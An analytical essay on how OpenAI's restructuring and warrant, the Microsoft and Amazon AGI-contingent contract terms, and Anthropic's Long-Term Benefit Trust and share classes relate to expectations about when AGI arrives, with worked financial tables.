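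A tenfold rise in the share price would make OpenAI worth $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. If the company issues new shares to raise money, it will have to be worth more to reach that price. With 50% more shares, it would have to be worth $7.5 trillion.

OpenAI's first tax filing since the restructuring lists the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion on 31 December 2025. That made the Foundation the largest US charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of the holdings was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares, which IT之家 describes as warrants.

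The second figure is much less certain than the first. The warrant pays nothing unless the price rises tenfold, so its value depends on how likely that rise is. Someone who expects AGI to make OpenAI worth $20 trillion by 2040 would value the warrant far more highly than someone who expects OpenAI to become an ordinary successful software company.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, about one and a half times its value at closing. If the Foundation has kept all its shares, the share price has risen by about the same proportion. For the warrant to pay anything, the price would have to reach roughly six and a half times its current level by October 2040, which requires growth of about 14% a year.

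### Does the warrant reward haste?

In its statement on the restructuring, Not For Private Gain argued that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution might be better for the public. It warned that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions on whether OpenAI may release a model.

As OpenAI describes the warrant, the condition is that the share price has risen tenfold at the end of 15 years. The Foundation would therefore gain nothing extra from the warrant if the price reached that target in 2030 rather than 2039. The statement instead describes the condition as a tenfold rise *within* 15 years, which suggests that reaching the target sooner matters.

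The deadline could still encourage haste, depending on when directors expect AGI. If the committee were considering a six-month delay to test a model, a director who expects OpenAI to build AGI in 2028 could assume that the share price would have about 12 years to recover. One who expects it in early 2040 might worry that the delay would push the gains past the deadline and leave the warrant worthless. So the charge that the deadline encourages haste is weakest if OpenAI's leaders are right that AGI is close. A delay could also let a rival take OpenAI's customers permanently, but that would reduce the value of the ordinary shares too.

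More seriously, the warrant rewards risk. Suppose a cautious plan would definitely multiply the share price by eight by 2040, while a reckless plan has an even chance of multiplying it by 16 or reducing it to zero. Both plans multiply the value of the Foundation's ordinary shares by eight on average. But the warrant pays nothing under the cautious plan and has a 50% chance of paying under the reckless one, so a foundation that cared only about its wealth would choose the reckless plan.

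The old structure gave the nonprofit a similar and probably stronger incentive. The nonprofit would have received very little until profits passed $275 billion, and every dollar after that. The structure set no deadline, but investors still had a reason to hurry, because a capped return is worth more the sooner they receive it.

Directors don't personally receive the Foundation's money, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider only the mission. The warrant could bias directors only if they believed a richer charity can do more good, which is a weaker temptation than personal profit. Directors who think OpenAI's success is itself good for humanity would be biased with or without the warrant.

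### What the public gained and lost

The nonprofit had very little money before the restructuring. Fortune (2026) reported that its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI moved its work to the new company. The OpenAI Foundation's tax filing for 2024 shows net assets of about $14 million. That figure left out the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps, so the increase to $167 billion in a year overstates its gain.

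The next table compares what the nonprofit would get under the old and new terms if OpenAI eventually paid out a given total to all its owners. It assumes that every limit, including the nonprofit's, grew by 20% a year. It leaves out the warrant and any investors who joined after the 2023 agreement.

| Total paid out | Old terms, 2023 caps | Old terms, after ten 20% rises | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
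| $200 billion | At most $6 billion | At most $38 billion | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | At most $38 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With the 2023 caps, the nonprofit does better under the old terms once the total passes about $360 billion. After ten years of increases in the caps, that threshold is about $2.3 trillion. The old terms are therefore better for the public if AGI makes OpenAI immensely profitable, especially if that happens soon, while the new terms are better if OpenAI is a moderate success or takes a long time to become a very large one.

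The blogger Zvi thinks the public lost heavily, as he writes in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He quotes a promise by Brockman that if OpenAI created enormous value, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". He also cites calculations by the economist Anton Korinek, whose lowest estimate of AGI's worldwide value is $1.25 quadrillion. If 1% of that reached OpenAI's owners, the nonprofit would have received over $12 trillion under the 2023 caps, whereas its 26% stake would bring in $3.25 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. These figures are very speculative, but the caps were meant for this kind of outcome.

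The nonprofit's loss is harder to calculate at more familiar valuations. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026. If its owners had divided that sum under the old terms, with two annual increases in the caps, the nonprofit would have received about $465 billion, more than twice the value of its stake. But investors agreed to that valuation knowing the caps were gone. They would presumably have paid less for capped shares, and OpenAI might have been a smaller company.

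The nonprofit's right to excess profits also depended on OpenAI's willingness to keep it. The company had already let Microsoft's cap grow, and might have loosened the caps again whenever it needed money. A 26% stake is harder to take away, though issuing new shares can dilute it. The attorneys general hired financial advisers to check that the nonprofit was getting a fair deal, according to 80,000 Hours, but outsiders can't repeat that check without the warrant's formula. The deal was better for the nonprofit than the stake of about $30 billion reportedly under discussion in January 2025, which would have been 9% to 19% of the company.

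A person's AGI timeline also affects which arrangement seems better. Under the old terms, the nonprofit might have received almost nothing until after AGI, when it would be too late to fund research on preparing for it. Someone who expects AGI in a few years and wants to fund that research should see an advantage in having shares now. But the same person should regret losing the excess profits more than someone who thinks AGI is decades away.

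The Foundation has so far made little use of the advantage. It has promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, a commitment it announced without a timetable. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025. According to IT之家, it approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars of that.

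## Contracts that change when AGI is declared

The profit caps limited how much money Microsoft could make from OpenAI, and the AGI clause limited which OpenAI technology it could use. From July 2019 to April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies have not published their full contracts, so outsiders know about them only from announcements, court testimony and press reports about documents OpenAI gave to investors.

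| Version | Who decides | Test for AGI | What changes at AGI | Fixed dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board, according to its later website | Not published | Microsoft gets no rights to AGI | None announced |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft loses access to later models | 2030, for access to new technology |
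| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Not published | Microsoft loses exclusivity, research rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue | 2030 for research, 2032 for models and products |
| February 2026 | As in October 2025 | As in October 2025 | As in October 2025 | As in October 2025 |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing, as far as the announcement shows | 2030 for revenue share, 2032 for models and products |

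### Technology short of AGI

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power but did not want to raise it by building a product, which it said would distract from research (OpenAI, 2019). Instead, it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

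At first, OpenAI could withhold even technology that was not AGI from Microsoft. The exception for AGI became more important as Microsoft gained rights to everything else. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), Microsoft's three investments brought it an exclusive licence, a say in major decisions that affected its use of the technology, and the right to place 20 of its own employees at OpenAI.

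The 2019 announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. This differs from the Charter's definition. A system that excelled at physics, mathematics and musical composition might fit the announcement's description even if it could not do most paid work. The public does not know which definition the first contract used, or whether it defined AGI at all.

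VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes a later passage from OpenAI's website saying that the nonprofit's six directors would decide when AGI had been attained and that AGI would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The directors did not need Microsoft's agreement, so Microsoft was in effect betting that they would not declare AGI soon.

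### The $100 billion test

Microsoft had become more worried about its dependence on OpenAI by the time it made its largest investment, $10 billion in 2023. Nadella wrote in an April 2022 internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, GeekWire reported from the trial. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software in its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up the stronger company. Nadella was thinking about a business risk that would have existed even if AGI were impossible.

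The Information reported in December 2024 that the 2023 agreement contained a financial test for AGI. According to a summary quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, a total of about $100 billion.

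Accounts of the test differ. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to a definition much like the Charter's. But *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) says Microsoft could lose access to future models if the board declared AGI *or* if the technology reached a profit threshold. If OpenAI had to meet both conditions, it could not cut Microsoft off until its technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft in full. If either condition was enough, the board could have done so whenever it liked by declaring AGI.

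The $100 billion figure probably came from the profit caps, since Microsoft's cap was $92 billion. If the contract tied the AGI test to that rising cap instead of a fixed sum, the test would have become harder to meet every year. After five increases of 20%, Microsoft's cap alone would have been about $229 billion.

Profit is a poor guide to whether a system is AGI. A chatbot that made a profit of $5 billion a year could reach $100 billion in 20 years without being able to do most jobs. A system that could do every job might never make that much if several rivals had equally good ones and competition drove prices down. The profit test makes more sense as a way to protect investors from losing their rights before OpenAI could repay them.

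The test was also harder to apply than it looks, because it depended on whether OpenAI's systems could generate the required profits. Someone would have had to predict those profits rather than read them from the accounts. OpenAI was losing money in 2024 and expected its first annual profit in 2029. On that forecast, it would have struggled to show before the end of the decade that it had met the test, however capable its models became.

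According to The Decoder, a source also told The Information that Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. It is unclear how this fits with the other reports that declaring AGI would have cut off Microsoft's access to later models. The contract may have set different terms for different kinds of technology.

### Musk's claim about GPT-4

In his first lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco in February 2024, Musk asked the court to apply the clause by ruling that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. Microsoft was already selling products built on GPT-4. The complaint cited a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers described the model as an early, incomplete version of AGI. It also alleged that the directors who joined OpenAI's board after Altman's return were not equipped to decide independently when AGI had arrived.

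GPT-4 was a weak candidate for AGI, and it later scored 27% on a test that compares AI with a well-educated adult. According to The Decoder, OpenAI managers showed staff a five-level scale in July 2024, ranging from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation, and said the company was only nearing the second level.

Musk dropped the lawsuit that June, before the judge ruled on the claim, and sued again in federal court in August. No court has decided what counted as AGI under Microsoft's contract.

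But the lawsuit was right that the board could declare AGI and nobody outside the company had an obvious way to make it do so, which was a real weakness. Musk was in effect asking the judge to make the declaration instead. OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, but it also had a strong reason not to, because it was losing money and relied on Microsoft for computing.

### The dispute in 2025

The clause became a bargaining tool in 2025, when OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for its restructuring. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Microsoft contract negotiation is a necessary step toward a future IPO* lists the main sticking points as Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models, what would happen if OpenAI developed AGI, and whether OpenAI could use other cloud companies. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

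Ticong reports that the contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop its own AGI. If OpenAI's board declared AGI, Microsoft could keep using existing models but might lose access to newer ones, and it would have had no right to use the research it had paid for to prepare a replacement.

Microsoft could have feared an AGI declaration without expecting AGI soon. Suppose its executives saw a 2% chance that OpenAI would build AGI by 2030, but a 20% chance that the board would *declare* AGI by then to gain an advantage in a dispute. The second number would determine how much they would pay to change the clause. So Microsoft's eagerness to renegotiate doesn't show that its own timeline had shortened.

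TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause* also reports friction between the companies over an unpublished OpenAI paper that set out five levels of general AI. The contract treated AGI as something OpenAI either had or didn't have, whereas the paper apparently treated it as a matter of degree. If OpenAI had published a scale with AGI at the top, Microsoft could have cited it against a declaration made two levels lower, though a scale with AGI near the bottom would have helped OpenAI.

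TMCnet's account is second-hand and does not show that the contract kept OpenAI from publishing the paper. If the contract did prevent publication, an unfortunate side effect of the AGI clause was that the public learned less about how OpenAI measured its progress.

OpenAI and Microsoft also found other partners. OpenAI began using Oracle for computing, while Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude to its office software and Musk's Grok to its cloud service. The AGI clause gave Microsoft a reason to add other companies' models, but any large company might want a second supplier.

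### The expert panel

The companies announced a non-binding outline of a new deal in September 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and signed the final version on 28 October, the day the recapitalisation closed. OpenAI (2025) began its announcement of the deal with Microsoft's support for the restructuring. Microsoft also gained the right to use OpenAI's models after AGI, which its early agreements had not included. That right would last through 2032, with "appropriate safety guardrails".

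This is roughly what contract theory predicts when a lab needs its investor's help. OpenAI could no longer threaten to cut Microsoft off, and it promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, it got its restructuring and more freedom to work with other companies.

Under the new terms, AGI would still have changed several things:

- Microsoft's licence would have stopped being exclusive, and OpenAI could have sold access to its models through other cloud companies.
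- OpenAI would have stopped sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030.

The research rights covered models that OpenAI used only internally or for research. If OpenAI initially reserved its best models for its own research, Microsoft could have lost the right to see them just as they became most valuable. Microsoft would have kept other rights, including rights to model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

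Whether the 2030 date mattered depends on one's timeline. The invented forecaster from the first table of probabilities gave a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, so they would see at least a 75% chance that the research rights would end on that date rather than through a declaration of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would "define what that means" then. If the panel had accepted such a system as AGI, Microsoft's research rights would have ended almost three years early.

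The panel could only verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made, so it protected Microsoft against a premature declaration but not against OpenAI building AGI and choosing not to say so. This focus was sensible because OpenAI had more to gain from declaring AGI early under the new terms. It would have saved money and could have sold its models more widely, and it had less reason to fear Microsoft's reaction now that Microsoft would keep the models.

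The companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how the contract defined AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that Altman and Nadella had no shared definition or timeline when they appeared together on a podcast. They may have agreed on a definition in the contract and still disagreed in conversation. But if the contract left the definition vague, whoever chose the experts would have strongly influenced the result.

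Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which OpenAI had previously barred. If it used OpenAI's technology for this before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to keep its models below a set computing limit. The companies said this limit was much higher than what the leading models of the time had needed.

### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

In February 2026 OpenAI made another deal that may have depended on AGI. Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion by the end of March and $35 billion later. While the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported that the second payment would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or moving towards a stock market listing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon's $50B OpenAI Investment Tied to AGI Milestone or IPO*. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites the Financial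 Times for the AGI condition.

Amazon's filings confirm only part of this. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that it had to buy the remaining shares once OpenAI either met "specified milestones" or listed its shares, and that the commitment would end on 31 December 2028. Amazon also filed the agreement, *Equity Commitment* (2026), which required it to pay within five business days of hearing that a "Mandatory Funding Event" had happened. But Amazon redacted the definition of that event, so only press reporting supports the AGI condition.

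Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." This is consistent with press reports that a payment under the Amazon deal would have started when OpenAI reached AGI, because Altman ruled out only deals that stop at that point. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works and what they're keeping secret* instead took his statement as a sign that Amazon's milestone was not AGI.

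Amazon could also buy the shares at any time without waiting for a milestone. If OpenAI had clearly built AGI, its shares would probably have been worth far more than the agreed price, and Amazon would have wanted to buy them. The obligation would have hurt Amazon only if OpenAI had met the milestone on paper while its shares were worth less than the agreed price. Amazon therefore had more reason to care about how the milestone was defined than about when OpenAI met it. It would also have had only five business days to pay, which left little time to dispute whether OpenAI had met the milestone.

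If the reports are right, the companies considered it possible that OpenAI might reach AGI within three years, because a milestone that expires at the end of 2028 would not otherwise make sense. The reports don't show that either company expected this. A stock market listing would also have met the condition and seemed likely to come first, so including the AGI milestone carried little risk.

Amazon finished paying for its investment in OpenAI by the end of July 2026. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon gave no reason for the payments. The first was probably voluntary, because a milestone would normally have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once. The second could also have been voluntary. OpenAI had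 not declared AGI, so an AGI condition probably never took effect, unless the undisclosed milestone was much easier to meet than the Charter's definition of AGI.

Terms like these seem to be rare. Amazon and Microsoft have both invested in Anthropic, and neither appears to have announced a condition that depends on AGI. The quarterly report quoted by Calcbench describes Amazon's investment as notes that convert into non-voting shares, alongside a contract for cloud services. The extract is short, though, and the underlying contracts could include other terms.

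### From "unchanged" to gone

On the day of the Amazon deal, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their own agreement had not changed. The version published by OpenAI (2026) includes the sentence "AGI definition and processes are unchanged." Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and its cloud service, Azure, remained the only one that could provide basic access to OpenAI's models. With basic access, a customer sends a single request and gets a single answer. Amazon could sell a more complex service that keeps track of earlier work.

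The arrangement lasted two months. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. GeekWire cites a report by The Information that the cap is $38 billion.

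The announcement does not mention the expert panel or the rights to OpenAI's research, so the contract may still end those rights when the panel verifies AGI. But Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman's later remark that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger supports them.

### Why the clause ended

If people at both companies had come to expect AGI sooner, they might have wanted to settle the matter while they still could. Altman's public statements point that way, but the new terms on revenue are a strange choice for a company that expected AGI within a year or two. Under the old terms, OpenAI would have stopped paying Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. Here is an invented example, in which OpenAI owes $10 billion a year from the start of 2027 and the reported limit of $38 billion applies to everything it pays from then on:

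| Panel verifies AGI at the end of | Total paid under October 2025 terms | Total paid under April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $10 billion | $38 billion |
| 2029 | $30 billion | $38 billion |
| 2032 | $60 billion | $38 billion |
| Never | No announced limit | $38 billion |

The new terms are better for OpenAI than the old ones only if AGI comes late. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates that the payments will reach the limit around 2028. On that estimate, the old terms would have been cheaper for OpenAI only if the panel had verified AGI before then. Either OpenAI's negotiators did not count on that happening, or they wanted the rest of the deal enough to accept the risk.

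Microsoft gave up payments that AGI could have ended in exchange for payments that AGI cannot affect, which is more consistent with expecting AGI sooner than later. But it would have made the same choice if it had only feared a dispute with the panel, and the announcement does not show that its forecast had changed.

The difficulty of defining AGI must have made the clause less attractive. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Nadella had been dismissive of companies that award themselves AGI milestones. The sums that depended on the definition also grew each year. Yet the definition had been a problem since 2019, and the companies had reaffirmed it only two months before they dropped the clause. The difficulty helps explain why they replaced AGI with dates and a sum of money, but not why they did so in April.

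OpenAI's plan to list its shares, for which it had filed by June, explains the timing better. Before a listing, a company must describe its main risks to investors, and OpenAI would have struggled to explain a large expense that might end when an unnamed panel recognised AGI. It had already warned in a document resembling a prospectus that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a 'Risk Factor' Ahead of Potential IPO*. PitchBook calculates that without the $38 billion limit, OpenAI could not become cash-flow positive before its computing bills peak. In its announcement, OpenAI promises "greater predictability".

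Competition between cloud companies was probably at least as important. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, and that Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but had not gone to court. The April amendment permitted what OpenAI was already doing. It also removed one of the main reasons to argue about AGI, since Microsoft no longer had exclusive rights that a declaration of AGI could end.

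Microsoft had its own reasons to agree. One analyst quoted by Foley suggests the amendment would ease regulators' concerns about customers being locked in to Microsoft. Another thinks Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and turning to Anthropic, which was arguably the industry leader by then. If Microsoft could buy good models from several labs, it would lose less if one of them withheld its best work.

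The clause's history fits the prediction that companies will replace a trigger that one side can declare with one based on a sum of money, an outside judge's decision or a date. OpenAI and Microsoft tried all three, in that order. Over the same period, public forecasts of AGI moved earlier and the sums at stake grew, and either change could have made a vague trigger intolerable. The best-documented pressures in April 2026 were commercial, and most of them could arise in other industries.

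Because of the remaining dates, the licence's value to Microsoft still depends on when OpenAI builds AGI. Microsoft can use AGI for about three years under the present licence if OpenAI builds it in 2029, but will have to negotiate again if OpenAI builds it in 2033.

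## Anthropic's public benefit status, trust and founder share

OpenAI and Microsoft argued for years about who could declare AGI. Anthropic avoided that problem by letting trustees choose most of its directors, whether or not anyone thinks AGI has arrived. But the trustees' power grew on a schedule, so it mattered whether they would gain all of it before AGI came. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it also gave its founders a special share with just over half the votes on most other questions.

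### Why public benefit status was not enough

Anthropic's public benefit purpose, as stated in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), requires the company to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The first version, from 2021, referred instead to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026). Neither version mentions AGI or a date, so the founders could have written either one regardless of when they expected AGI.

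PBC status allows directors to put the public ahead of profit, but stockholders can still vote them out for doing so. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it wanted directors to be accountable to someone who would care about both the public and the stockholders.

Anthropic based its argument for the Trust on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a deal. Customers and suppliers can bargain with Anthropic over terms, but someone harmed by a cyberattack that used its models cannot. Anthropic thought AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, and that ordinary corporate governance serves the public worse as externalities grow. It expected profit and public benefit to be compatible most of the time, so it designed the Trust for extreme events. For example, trustees could make sure the company's leaders had a reason to check new models for catastrophic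 risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

Most of this argument depends on how powerful AI becomes rather than when. But Anthropic also said that AI was advancing so fast that laws and social norms had not caught up, and that reason does depend on timelines. If AGI were forty years away, governments would have plenty of time to regulate it, and a company would have less need to build its own substitute for regulation.

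### What the trustees can do

The Trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. The trustees must tell a committee of Anthropic's board before appointing anyone.

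The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which has no claim on profits but lets them elect and remove directors. Anthropic must also warn them before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post written shortly before the listing, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the company's 2024 certificate entitles the trustees to five days' notice of a share transfer that large. Five days might be enough to replace a director if the trustees had a candidate ready, but it is very little time to investigate a deal.

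The trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to the company's filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, but the Trust would normally have to do this through the directors it elects. If those directors wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees could replace them, but the model might be on sale by then. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

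It is unclear whether Anthropic's board has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit rule requiring the company to defer to its board on that decision.

### Who could overrule the trustees before the listing

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to repair it. The trustees can agree on changes with the board or with the other stockholders. Anthropic also included "failsafe" provisions that allow very large majorities of stockholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

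Critics found this worrying, because a trust that stockholders can abolish may not restrain them. Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written when the size of these majorities was still unknown. AI Lab Watch later obtained the certificate from the State of Delaware and found two ways to reach the stockholder approval needed to change the Trust's rights:

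| Period | By separate groups | By everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | Over half of the founders' voting shares, over half of the shares from the 2021 funding round, and over half of other investors' voting shares | 75% of all votes |
| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' voting shares, half of the shares from the 2021 round, and 75% of other investors' voting shares | 85% of all votes |

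The thresholds rose because Anthropic expected to need fewer repairs as it gained experience and expected the stakes to grow. Raising them over time makes sense if AGI comes late, but if AGI had come in 2024, the Trust would have faced its greatest test when it was easiest to weaken.

At least 75% of the board also had to approve any change. With five directors, that meant four votes, so once the Trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have to agree. For part of 2024, however, the board had only four members, one of them elected by the Trust. If the rule counted only filled seats, the other three made up exactly 75% and could have approved a change without the Trust's director.

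By October 2026, loops had found nothing in the certificate that let other stockholders overrule the Trust, and had concluded that any such power must come from the trust agreement, which was not public.

### A schedule that depended on money

Anthropic created the Class T stock in May 2023 and promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. It said the delay would give it time to correct mistakes. It also assumed that a young company works best with few people involved in its decisions, while a mature one affects society more and so needs more checks.

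According to the certificate, quoted in a comment on the forum version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the phase-in of the Trust's power to elect directors would end on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition applied first, so the Trust gained the right to elect two of five directors in July 2024 and three in November 2024, about two and a half years before the 2027 deadline.

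The amount of money raised is a fairly good trigger for anyone worried about AGI arriving early. Training leading models had become very expensive, so a company close to AGI would probably have raised $6 billion already. Fundraising is also much easier to verify than AGI. The trigger would have failed if someone at Anthropic had found a cheap way to build AGI, or if AGI had arrived during the eight-month wait.

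But a funding milestone could have an ordinary purpose. Founders often want few constraints while a company is small, and investors may be wary of an untested trust. When Anthropic created the Class T stock, it also gave its newest investors their own board seat. The delay could have been part of the deal with those investors, even if nobody negotiating it had thought about AGI.

### The chance that AGI arrives first

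In May 2023, the four-year delay looked riskier to people with shorter timelines. Suppose a director's median estimate for the arrival of AGI is five years, with the same chance each year until it arrives. If that yearly chance is p, then (1 − p)⁵ = 0.5, so p is about 13%. The chance of AGI within four years is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, or about 43%. With a median of 20 years, the yearly chance is 3.4% and the chance within four years is 13%.

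The table repeats the calculation for the dates on which the Trust gained the right to a majority and, in April 2026, seems to have actually had one:

| Median time to AGI, as of May 2023 | AGI by November 2024 | AGI by April 2026 | AGI by May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 19% | 33% | 43% |
| 10 years | 10% | 18% | 24% |
| 20 years | 5% | 10% | 13% |

A constant yearly chance is a simplification, because many people who expect AGI think the chance rises each year as AI improves. If it rises steadily from zero, the probability of AGI within four years falls to about 36% for the director with a five-year median, which is still a serious risk, and to about 3% for the director with a 20-year median, who could almost ignore it.

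The four-year limit is not what we would expect from founders who thought AGI was close and considered the Trust essential for handling it. They may have expected to raise $6 billion quickly, trusted themselves to handle AGI in the meantime, or thought AGI was further away. The phase-in fits all three explanations, so we cannot tell from it which is right.

### How long the seats stayed empty

The Trust was slow to use its power to elect directors. It planned to elect its first in September 2023 but did not announce its choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. After it gained the right to elect a majority of the board, it took 17 months to do so.

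| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei writes that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later |
| November 2024 | The Trust gains the right to elect three of five directors |
| February 2026 | The Trust gains the right to elect four of seven |
| April 2026 | The Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, apparently its fourth director |
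| May 2026 | Kreps resigns, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three by stockholders |
| May 2027 | The original deadline for a majority |

Anthropic did not say who had elected Chris Liddell, a former White House official, to its board, but loops infers by process of elimination that the Trust did. If that is right, directors elected by the Trust made up a majority for only a few weeks in 2026. In late October, three weeks before the listing, the board still had a vacancy, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

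The vacancy mattered because the certificate in force that autumn gave the chief executive the tie-breaking vote. If the three directors elected by the Trust had opposed the three elected by stockholders, Amodei, who was one of the six, would normally have decided the matter.

If the powerful AI Amodei forecast had arrived in January 2026, the Trust would by then have had the right to appoint a majority of the board for over a year without using it. The trustees could still have filled the seats in an emergency, but they would have had to recognise the emergency, agree on candidates and brief them while it was happening.

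We can't conclude that the trustees expected AGI to come late. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, only three of the original five remained after Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024. The trustees may also have struggled to find qualified, willing candidates without conflicts of interest. Still, people who thought AGI might be two years away had good reason to hurry.

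### Five classes of shares

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other stockholders | 49.9% of general votes between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees, except the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
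| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General votes cover stockholder proposals and the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. The founders can win these votes even if every other stockholder opposes them. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of such votes. Issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%.

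The founders wanted these votes because they own little of the company. Amodei held about 2% before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. With ordinary voting, the seven founders would have had a small minority of the votes, and giving shares away would have left them with even fewer.

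This arrangement is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but founders with no view about AGI also like to keep control. The Class F share is therefore poor evidence that timelines influenced Anthropic's governance. The Trust's right to elect a majority of the board is better evidence of some unusual belief, since it takes control away from the founders, but that belief may be about how powerful AI will be rather than when it will arrive.

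Investors accepted the terms readily. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of Class N shares to seven companies: Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC's investment arm. Zinner puts Anthropic's total proceeds at about $117 billion after fees. Roberto Tallarita had expected companies that firmly limit profits to attract less capital, but Anthropic limited investors' votes, not their profits, and investors seem to mind limits on votes much less.

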